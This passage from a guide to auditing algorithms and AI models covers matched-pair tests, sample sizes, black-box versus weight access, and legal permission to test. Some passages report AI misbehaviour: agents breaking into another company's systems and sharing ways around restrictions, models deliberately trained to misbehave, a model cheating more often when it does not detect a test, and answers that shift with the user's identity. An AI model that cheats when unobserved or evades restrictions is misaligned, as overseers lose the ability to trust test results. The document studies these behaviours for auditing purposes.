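Planting a fault in a model can also make the fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two of them showed the planted behaviour equally often, in about 71% of cases, but the training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 such models, a tool that reads words from a model's internal activity tended to reveal more about the planted behaviour when the model's general knowledge was intact. A low success rate in a test may therefore reflect damage from the training rather than poor auditing.

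Some evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude 4 models tended to drift into ecstatic spiritual language. But auditors were much less successful at anticipating the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) traced the incident to four kinds of behaviour, including asking other agents for help and sharing ways around restrictions. Standard alignment tests didn't measure most of these, and safety researchers hadn't singled them out as especially worrying.

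Slocum and colleagues reproduced all four behaviours in publicly available models, using a simplified copy of the original setting. They say they succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. An auditing agent built on Petri could also bring out each behaviour from a general description, though requests for help took far more attempts than the others. Letting agents learn from earlier attempts cut the computation needed to find that behaviour by a factor of 2.2. So agents can already do much of the testing, even for natural faults, if someone gives them the hypothesis, but in this case nobody had thought of it in time.

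A fairer test of auditing agents would use faults that were discovered only after a model's release. Researchers could give agents the original version of the model, without telling them about the faults, and count how many of the known faults they found. The agents would have to run on models trained before the faults became public, because otherwise their training data might include the answers.

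## Step two: choosing the inputs

Suppose the auditor of the warehouse hiring tool wants to test whether it gives applications lower scores when they carry a woman's name. The auditor can submit matched pairs, each made of two copies of one application that differ only in the name. If the auditor instead compared 500 applications from women with 500 from men, a gap in the scores could arise because the men had more warehouse experience. If the scores within a matched pair differ, the name is the only possible cause, unless the tool scores the same application differently from one day to the next. The auditor can check for that by submitting some copies twice.

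### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known experiment of this kind tested human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were far more common among white babies than black babies, or the reverse. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively black in the records but which many people didn't recognise as black.

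The researchers usually sent each employer four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, because an employer would probably notice two identical ones. They chose one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones at random to carry black-sounding names, and gave the other two white-sounding names. Across more than 1,300 advertisements, the same résumé sometimes had a white-sounding name and sometimes a black-sounding one, so differences between the résumés averaged out. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names (about one in 10) and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names (about one in 15).

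Auditing software is easier in this respect because an auditor can usually submit both copies of an application as separate requests, and the software won't compare them.

### Searching for real people

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, had to use real people's names because a made-up name might have produced no ad. The ads that mentioned arrests came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and appeared when somebody searched for an exact first and last name.

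Sweeney started with 63 first names, most of them from earlier studies of births. To find full names, she searched for phrases like "Ebony PhD" and looked through a website that lists people with an online presence. This gave her 2,184 full names. Many came with photographs, which she used to check how well the first names indicated race. Of the people pictured, 88% of those with black-identifying names were black and 96% of those with white-identifying names were white. Some names were much weaker signals; only 10 of the 21 Jamals with photographs, for example, were black.

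Her null hypothesis was that ads suggesting an arrest would appear equally often for both groups. She searched for each name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, which also carried Google's ads. Before each search she cleared the browser's stored data so that earlier searches wouldn't affect the ads. On Reuters, 60% of the Instant Checkmate ads for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. The often-quoted figure of 25% comes from this comparison, since 60 is 25% more than 48. On Google, 92% of the company's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names.

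These percentages leave out names that produced no Instant Checkmate ad. If we count every name searched, the gap is larger, with about 35% of black-identifying names and 23% of white-identifying names bringing up an "arrest" ad on Reuters.

Real people also differ in ways an auditor can't control, such as their profession or how famous they are. Sweeney partly dealt with this by looking at the professionals and the people from the website separately. The gap on Reuters appeared in both groups but was wider among the professionals (63% against 47%) than among the others (57% against 51%).

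### What else a name signals

The main objection to these experiments is that a name can suggest social class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts with the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, 92% of the white girls had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of the black girls. If employers were avoiding applicants who seemed poor, the experiment would overstate how much they cared about race.

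Bertrand and Mullainathan replied that, if class were the explanation, names associated with better-educated mothers should get more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. They found the opposite tendency in all four groups, but this is weak evidence. They had sent only about 70 résumés for each male name, enough to produce a handful of callbacks, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

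Later research strengthens the objection. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, drew on five surveys with more than 11,000 responses in total. Gaddis (2017) found that people are more likely to perceive names as black when less educated black mothers tend to choose them (DaShawn, Tanisha) than when highly educated black mothers do (Jalen, Nia). An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick strong signals of class too. Names can also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, points out that earlier researchers had chosen names from particular birth years without asking people how old they thought someone with each name would be.

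There are several partial remedies. The auditor can survey people about the class and age that each name suggests, then choose white-sounding and black-sounding names with similar ratings. The auditor can also state the candidate's age, address and education in each application, so that less has to be guessed from the name. Using many names prevents one odd name from deciding the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of AI résumé screening, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. It gave men and women of the same race the same surnames.

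Even if these remedies fail, the audit shows that the system treats some names worse than others. An applicant named Lakisha loses the interview whatever the reason, though knowing the reason matters for deciding what to fix.

### The faces of 1,270 politicians

An input set can also mislead by including too few people from some groups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs. One was released by a US government agency and designed to be geographically diverse, but only 22 of its 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, too few to estimate an error rate for them with any precision.

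Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. They classified people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and people of one race can have very different skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Combining skin type with gender gave four groups, each with between 21% and 30% of the faces.

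The table shows how often each product got the person's gender wrong.

| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% might have found it acceptable. On the older government set, the overall rate would have been only about 2.2% if the software's error rate within each group had stayed the same, because 59% of the people in that set were lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would also have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but about twice as high for darker-skinned women.

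The African and European photographs differed in quality, which might have explained the results. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were consistent and its parliament included people of all skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, though the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the absence of errors among them is weak evidence.

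These figures come from tests in spring 2017, and a follow-up study found that the named companies had since improved their products. But disparities remain in face recognition, where software judges whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now tests such software regularly, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports gaps between groups in the September 2026 results. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), British police inspectors found in November that the software police use to search for suspects was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

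### From résumés to prompts

Auditors now use the same designs on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job postings with invented candidates and asked them to answer in one word whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Every model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names sounded black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

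Gao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so their results might not apply to other wordings. Earlier research summarised in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that a model's answers can depend on a prompt's wording, its format and the order in which it lists the options. An audit should therefore vary these as well as the names.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked the models to rate applications one at a time, to make yes-or-no decisions, and to rank four candidates against each other. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But the candidate listed first of the four gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race they measured. An auditor who always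 listed the white candidate first could easily mistake this for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran prevented that by having each race appear equally often in every position.

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on how the models treated black applicants when the researchers compared the same applications under each wording. It had at first seemed to bias the models against them because, in the smaller set of prompts used for this check, the applications with black-sounding names were weaker than the others. An auditor can easily break a matched design in this way by taking a convenient sample from it. The researchers tried only two alternative wordings in one field, so wording could still matter in other cases.

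Their rankings also exposed a weakness of matched pairs. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the equal rankings were not evidence of fairness. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality and rotate the names so that each race had both strong and weak ones.

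Names are only one way to tell a model about a user. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or a dialect. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour black users with some cues and disfavour them with others. Overall, the choice of cue changed the models' answers more than the race it signalled.

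A cue for one attribute often carries other information too. Changing "I have had unexplained weight loss" to "I done had unexplained weight loss" signals a black speaker to many readers, but it also changes the grammar. Some attributes are impossible to isolate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether models prefer longer résumés, which failed because the longer versions also contained more information about the candidate. In such cases, the auditor should use several cues and name them in the conclusion. For example, "the model gives worse advice to users who write in this dialect" is easier to defend than "the model is biased against black users".

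### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the warehouse tool passes 15% of men and 10% of women. If the auditor tests 100 applications from each group, about 15 men and 10 women will pass, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs about 680 applications per group. The usual formula is:

n = (a + b)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

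- n is the number of cases in each group.
- a controls false alarms. A value of 1.96 means that, if the two groups really had the same pass rate, 5% of audits would still report a difference.
- b controls the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. A value of 0.84 gives 80% power.
- p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two pass rates, here 0.15 and 0.10. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance.
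- p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> is the difference the auditor wants to detect.

With these numbers, n is 2.8<sup>2</sup> × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or about 682. Smaller differences take many more cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting 12.5% against 10% would take about 2,500 cases per group. The auditor doesn't know the true rates beforehand, so it makes sense to choose the smallest difference that would matter and calculate n from that.

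Every group the auditor wants to compare needs this number of inputs. An audit with 680 women and 680 men provides little evidence about black women if only 60 of the women are black. Bertrand and Mullainathan had this problem. Among women applying for sales jobs, 8.4% of those with white-sounding names and 6.8% of those with black-sounding names got callbacks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they had sent only about 500 such résumés per group, and detecting a gap as large as the one in the whole experiment would have taken about 1,130. The result is therefore poor evidence that sales employers treated the women equally.

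Matched pairs can reduce the number of cases needed, because most of the variation between applicants cancels out. Suppose the tool passes only the man in 6% of pairs, passes only the woman in 1%, and treats both copies the same in the rest. The gap is still five percentage points, but a paired version of the formula gives about 220 pairs instead of 680 cases per group.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If an auditor sends one application to the same tool 680 times, the sample is still one application. Vohra and Ravikiran made 480 applications in each field by putting 40 names on 12 profiles, and they acknowledge that 12 is a small number to generalise from. They also tested their method by planting known gaps in the triage rankings, a useful precaution for any audit that might report finding nothing. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably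 distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

### Real or invented, ordinary or difficult

Auditors can invent cases, which gives them more control, or use real ones, which show what the system faces in use. The choice depends mostly on the hypothesis. Matched pairs have to be at least partly invented, because no two real applicants differ only in their names. A test of the four-fifths rule requires the actual applications, which contain personal information. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) removed personal details from real résumés before using them to compare several language models with a commercial hiring model.

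Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job websites and removed the names and contact details. They used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. This made the résumés realistic without matching anyone looking for work in the same city.

The auditor must also decide how difficult the cases should be. If every invented candidate is outstanding, the tool will pass them all, whatever their names. Most matched pairs are uninformative for this reason. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both candidates in 94% of pairs. Borderline candidates are more informative, but using only them would exaggerate how often a name matters among ordinary applicants. It is best to include both ordinary and borderline candidates and report their results separately.

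Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately used easy photographs, official portraits that are well lit and show people facing the camera. They expected error rates to be higher on more difficult photographs. This may matter in practice, because the police inspectors found that some officers had been searching with blurred images or images that contained several faces.

For a search engine, ordinary cases are the words people type. *How to conduct a DIY algorithm audit*, a 2024 guide from the Reynolds Journalism Institute, recommends starting with broad terms the general public would use, adding synonyms, and writing down the reasons for each choice. Otherwise an auditor could try hundreds of phrases and keep only those that produced something shocking.

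### Should the input set be public?

Publishing the inputs lets other people check them for mistakes and repeat the test. But a developer can then train the system on those cases, and may do so by accident because language models learn from text collected across the internet. A good score may then mean only that the model has memorised the test. A later audit therefore needs some new cases, as a repeat audit of the red-hair filter would.

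Leakage could even affect the names. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the lists in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study and a later experiment. The first study is so famous that descriptions of it are probably in every recent model's training data, along with the lesson that employers shouldn't discriminate against Lakisha and Jamal. Gao and colleagues suggest that later models stopped favouring white-sounding names because developers changed how they train them. That is plausible, but some models may also have learned to avoid bias with these names in particular, especially if they behave differently when they recognise a test. Repeating the audit with less familiar names from recent birth records would help separate the two explanations.

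Keeping the inputs secret prevents leakage, but then readers have to trust that the auditor chose them fairly. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the cases, keep the rest secret, and let a second auditor inspect the full set. Once the system's developer has seen the secret cases, the auditor should publish them and write new ones for the next audit. Testing a model through its developer's servers may itself reveal the secret cases, since the developer may record every prompt.

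## Step three: running the test

To test a hiring tool, the auditor may only need to upload a file of applications and save the scores. Online platforms are harder, because what they show depends on who is looking. Suppose an auditor suspects that a job site shows its best-paid vacancies to men more often than to women. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in a conference paper also called *Auditing Algorithms*, distinguished five ways of collecting the evidence:

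| Design | What the auditor would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the code that ranks the vacancies | Code alone seldom reveals how the site treats real people |
| Non-invasive user audit | Ask men and women what the site showed them | Men and women may also search for different things |
| Scraping | Have a program request and save many pages | It can miss what the site shows only to certain users |
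| Sock puppets | Create fake accounts, alike except for gender | Fake users may not behave like real ones |
| Crowdsourcing | Pay men and women to run the same searches and save the results | It costs more, and the testers differ in other ways |

Sock puppets work like matched pairs, so they would give the clearest evidence that gender caused the difference. They also let an auditor study how a site treats people with HIV, for example, without asking anyone to reveal a diagnosis. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) recommends overcoming the shortcomings of sock puppets by observing how systems respond to real users. That makes the evidence more realistic but harder to interpret. An auditor with the resources for both could use sock puppets to test whether gender has an effect and data from real users to estimate its size.

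Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, partly because sites that ban automated visitors rarely ban paid human ones. Researchers have used scraping most often. Of the 62 audits that Bandy (2021) reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 30 used scraping, 12 used sock puppets and only 4 examined code.

### Reading the code of X

Code audits are rare mainly because companies keep their code secret. Sandvig and colleagues describe an early exception from 1984, when US regulators required airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. American Airlines had programmed its reservation system, SABRE, which many travel agents used, to list American's own flights first.

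The social network X has voluntarily published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where the code depended on a model, list or setting that X hadn't published. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number. Grok, X's language model, now helps moderate and rank posts, and its instructions and weights are also unpublished.

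The published files also included old code that the current system never runs. A careless auditor could have mistaken 36 references to settings in that code for further dead ends. Even with a complete release, outsiders couldn't confirm that X runs the published code.

### Records that let others repeat the test

Whichever design the auditor uses, another auditor should be able to repeat the test. That requires a record of:

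- the exact version of the model and of any software around it
- the date and time of each run
- the settings, including any that control how much the answers vary at random
- the account, with its location and history
- every input and output in full, including hidden instructions and failed runs.

*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the evaluation group Transluce, sets a good example. The researchers tested whether models treat people differently depending on who they are. They fixed the version of the software through which they ran Claude and the date it reported to the model. They sent all requests for each publicly available model to one host, because different hosts may run the same model at different numerical precision. They also published the transcripts and disclosed small inconsistencies, such as a line about the operating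 system that varied between runs.

They also counted the failures. When they asked Claude to estimate its chance of solving a problem, it sometimes tried to solve the problem instead and never gave an estimate. They lost about 3% of those trials this way. They checked that the losses didn't fall mainly on one group of users, because that could have created a false difference.

Full transcripts matter most when the developer later withdraws the model. Nobody can then repeat the test, but other people can still use the transcripts to check how the auditor interpreted the answers.

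### How many runs?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of conversations. The chance that an auditor sees none in 100 independent conversations is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The auditor needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If the auditor runs n conversations and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million conversations. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the usual limit as 1/n, but that is too low. A system that fails once per 1,000 conversations on average would still have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure.

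These calculations assume that the auditor samples real conversations instead of asking one question 300 times. An auditor with a limited budget should usually try many inputs a few times each, then repeat the ones that gave worrying or inconsistent answers.

### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access. Models with the same training data or the same design can still behave differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of its behaviour. Black-box tests reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after the developer redesigns the model.

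To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity, g, that must not be greater than zero. If a hiring tool's pass rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points, then:

g = |men's pass rate − women's pass rate| − 0.05

The auditor then chooses a presumption, such as that the tool complies, and an acceptable rate of false alarms, and makes some assumptions, for example about who applies. If black-box tests could produce enough evidence to overturn the presumption when the tool breaks the rule, the auditor needs no further access. Otherwise, the auditor should ask for whatever information would make the test possible.

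New York City's hiring law is about outcomes, so Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access to check compliance, if the auditor knows what the applicant pool looks like. An auditor might need more access to check whether a model has "unlearned" someone's deleted data.

The presumption also affects whether companies cooperate. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the company benefits from handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't, the company has to supply enough evidence to clear itself.

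*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should see much more than a model's outputs. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also can't tell whether a model is safe in itself or a separate filter is blocking its dangerous answers.

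In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor rejects these criticisms. The auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and finding the cause is a job for engineers. This auditor uses all the available records of how the system treated real people instead of guessing at inputs.

That is a good answer for hiring software, although an uninvited outsider won't have those records. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose model. People keep finding new uses for such models, and one rare failure, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, could matter more than millions of good responses. Past records also can't show how the model would respond to an untried attack.

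Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Black-box tests are weakest as evidence that a system will never do something harmful.

### What more access adds

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples.

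With access to the weights, the auditor can also examine what happens inside the model. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If the chatbot's internal activity is the same whether a user claims to be conservative or liberal, it can't be adjusting its answers to suit them. That would be stronger evidence than a long list of balanced answers, though the auditor's tools might have missed a real difference.

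Training data can show where a problem came from. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check whether their test questions appear in the data. But the data can't show how the finished model behaves.

Details of the training procedure can expose a bad decision early. Around 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts. Its data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify them, even without being able to predict what followed.

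Internal documents help the auditor avoid repeating the developer's tests and concentrate on what those tests left out. They also show whether the developer knew about a fault before release, which black-box tests can't reveal. Staff can then explain decisions that the documents leave unclear, but interviews are probably the easiest evidence to slant, so the auditor should check the answers against records. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

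### Protecting the developer's secrets

Giving auditors more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival could learn from leaked training methods.

The protections Casper and colleagues propose include an interface that lets auditors run tests on the weights without copying them. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Such interfaces need careful design, because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

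Auditors could do the most sensitive work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts could also impose penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that developers' own employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to recruit them.

These protections seem adequate for many audits, but travelling to a secure room is slow, and a confidentiality agreement written to protect weights could also stop an auditor from reporting a fault. The agreement should therefore list what the auditor must keep secret and leave the auditor free to publish the rest.

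### Is the tested system the one people use?

A company being audited can supply a special version of its system for the test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a public ranking of chatbots, and released a different version to the public. An auditor can check for this by opening an ordinary account without telling the company, running some of the same inputs through it, and comparing the answers.

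Even an honest company may offer several versions of a model. Auditors usually test models through the interface for software developers, while most people use an app with its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce examined this difference in a study, published on August 31, 2026, of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. To avoid exposing real people to harm, it used 157 simulated users, who held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of various models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access so it could compare their apps with their developer interfaces. Apart from banners pointing users to sources of help, the apps weren't generally safer. That is reassuring, at least on this subject, for auditors who can test only the developer interface. But Transluce couldn't make the comparison for older models that the companies had already removed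 from their apps.

Developers may update a system without telling anyone, even during a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. To detect a change, the auditor can rerun the same 50 inputs every morning and look for an unusual shift in the answers. If one appears, the auditor should analyse the results from before and after it separately.

A model may behave differently during a test, so it is no longer safe to assume that, as Cen and Alur wrote in 2024, black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that this was a benchmark. Its predecessor's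 rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the research tentative, and this result comes from a single environment.

Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of the conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

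### Models that recognise the user

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Some software automatically gives the model the user's email address. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. They presented each identity as an email address and a short note about the person's background.

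Claude then did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity.

The average effects were small. Compared with the general public, well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident about the hard problems. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower out of 10. It didn't refuse their requests less often on average.

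Some individual effects were much larger. Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. That is nearly eight times the typical variation among ordinary users, so chance is an implausible explanation. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they appeared to come from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they appeared to come from Emily Bender, a linguist. The suspicion figures are less certain, because sampling noise alone typically moved one person's score by about 2.8 points. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results show how the model reacts to a name and are not evidence about the person.

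The researchers then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Askell's name lowered 22 models' confidence in their predictions, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When the researchers repeated most of the original study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the names of AI safety researchers again had some of the largest effects, but Askell's ranked 45th.

The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main Claude runs, another model found such mentions in 0.84% of the responses it checked. An auditor reading the reasoning would therefore probably miss the effect.

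The study may make the problem look more common than it is. Zhong and colleagues first ran a small pilot, then expanded the tasks in which identity seemed to matter and dropped others in which it didn't. They mostly measured what models said about themselves or other answers, not how well the models did important work. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models refused requests more often for people or organisations they liked less, but showed no sign of doing complex tasks worse for them.

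A famous safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may get different responses than other users do. Auditors should therefore remove their names and employers from the accounts they use, then repeat part of the test with other identities, including realistic ones. Both steps take little effort.

### Permission to test

Many websites' terms of service forbid automated visits or fake accounts. An auditor who breaks these terms may lose the account, be sued or, in some countries, be prosecuted.

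In the United States, researchers have mostly worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. In 2014, one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Act. But in 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) welcomed the leeway that recent rulings gave researchers, but advised them to check their legal position before scraping. This is still good advice because a company can sue for breach of contract even if no crime has occurred.

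Le Merrer and colleagues are more pessimistic about France. They write that without a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, auditors risk prosecution whatever they find. A court may also reject evidence if the auditor used real people's résumés without permission, but it may give little weight to results from invented résumés.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study serious risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither mentions source code nor excludes it. The law doesn't help someone who wants to audit a small company's hiring software.

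An auditor can also negotiate permission. Transluce signed agreements with the three companies that gave it special access and published a template that other auditors can adapt. But a company can refuse to sign, and it has more reason to if it has a lot to hide.

A safe harbour would protect auditors who don't have an agreement. It is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, not to punish people for good-faith research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to create safe harbours for AI auditing. The protection would cover only auditors who follow established best practices, so that criminals couldn't pass off an attack as research. This condition is reasonable, but it must be simple enough for amateurs to meet. Otherwise safe harbours would protect organisations like METR and Transluce but not the Twitter user who ran 92 trials of the cropping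 software.

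## Step four: analysing the results

Suppose the warehouse hiring tool's pass rates for men and women are allowed to differ by at most five percentage points. In the auditor's test, the tool passes 100 of 500 men (20%) and 85 of 500 women (17%). The measured gap is three points, but with this many applicants the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two points in women's favour to eight in men's. Because that range extends past the five-point limit, the auditor can't tell from this test alone whether the tool complies.

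Cen and Alur, who treat an audit as a hypothesis test, set out an order of work for answering such questions:

1. Choose a model, meaning a set of assumptions about where the data came from. Here, the auditor might assume that these 1,000 applicants resemble future ones.
2. Choose a tolerance, the share of compliant tools that the auditor is willing to accuse wrongly. A common choice is 5%.
3. Fix a decision rule that stays within the tolerance and catches as many non-compliant tools as possible.
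4. Gather the evidence.
5. Apply the rule.

The verdict also depends on the null hypothesis, which sets the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, a sensible rule is to reject that presumption only when the whole plausible range lies above five points. The range here starts well below five, so the tool passes. If the auditor presumes that the tool breaks the limit, the tool passes only if the whole range lies within five points. The range goes up to eight, so the tool fails on the same data. With 5,000 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, the range would shrink to between 1.5 and 4.5 points, and the tool would pass under either presumption.

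Cen and Alur think the right presumption depends on the context. It seems fair to presume non-compliance when a company holds the data and could easily supply more. An uninvited outsider about to accuse a company in public should presume compliance.

New York City's rules on hiring software show what can happen when nobody specifies the null hypothesis. They call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can only reject a null hypothesis, never confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool treats everyone equally, and this is true, an honest audit will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require, however much data it uses.

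### What 33 out of 33 shows

In Ishmael and Ziyi's audit, all 33 of the TikTok filter's outputs looked female, but no number of successes can prove a hypothesis containing the word "always", as theirs did. When a test finds no exceptions in n cases, the upper limit on the exception rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so exceptions could make up as much as 9% or so of similar cases.

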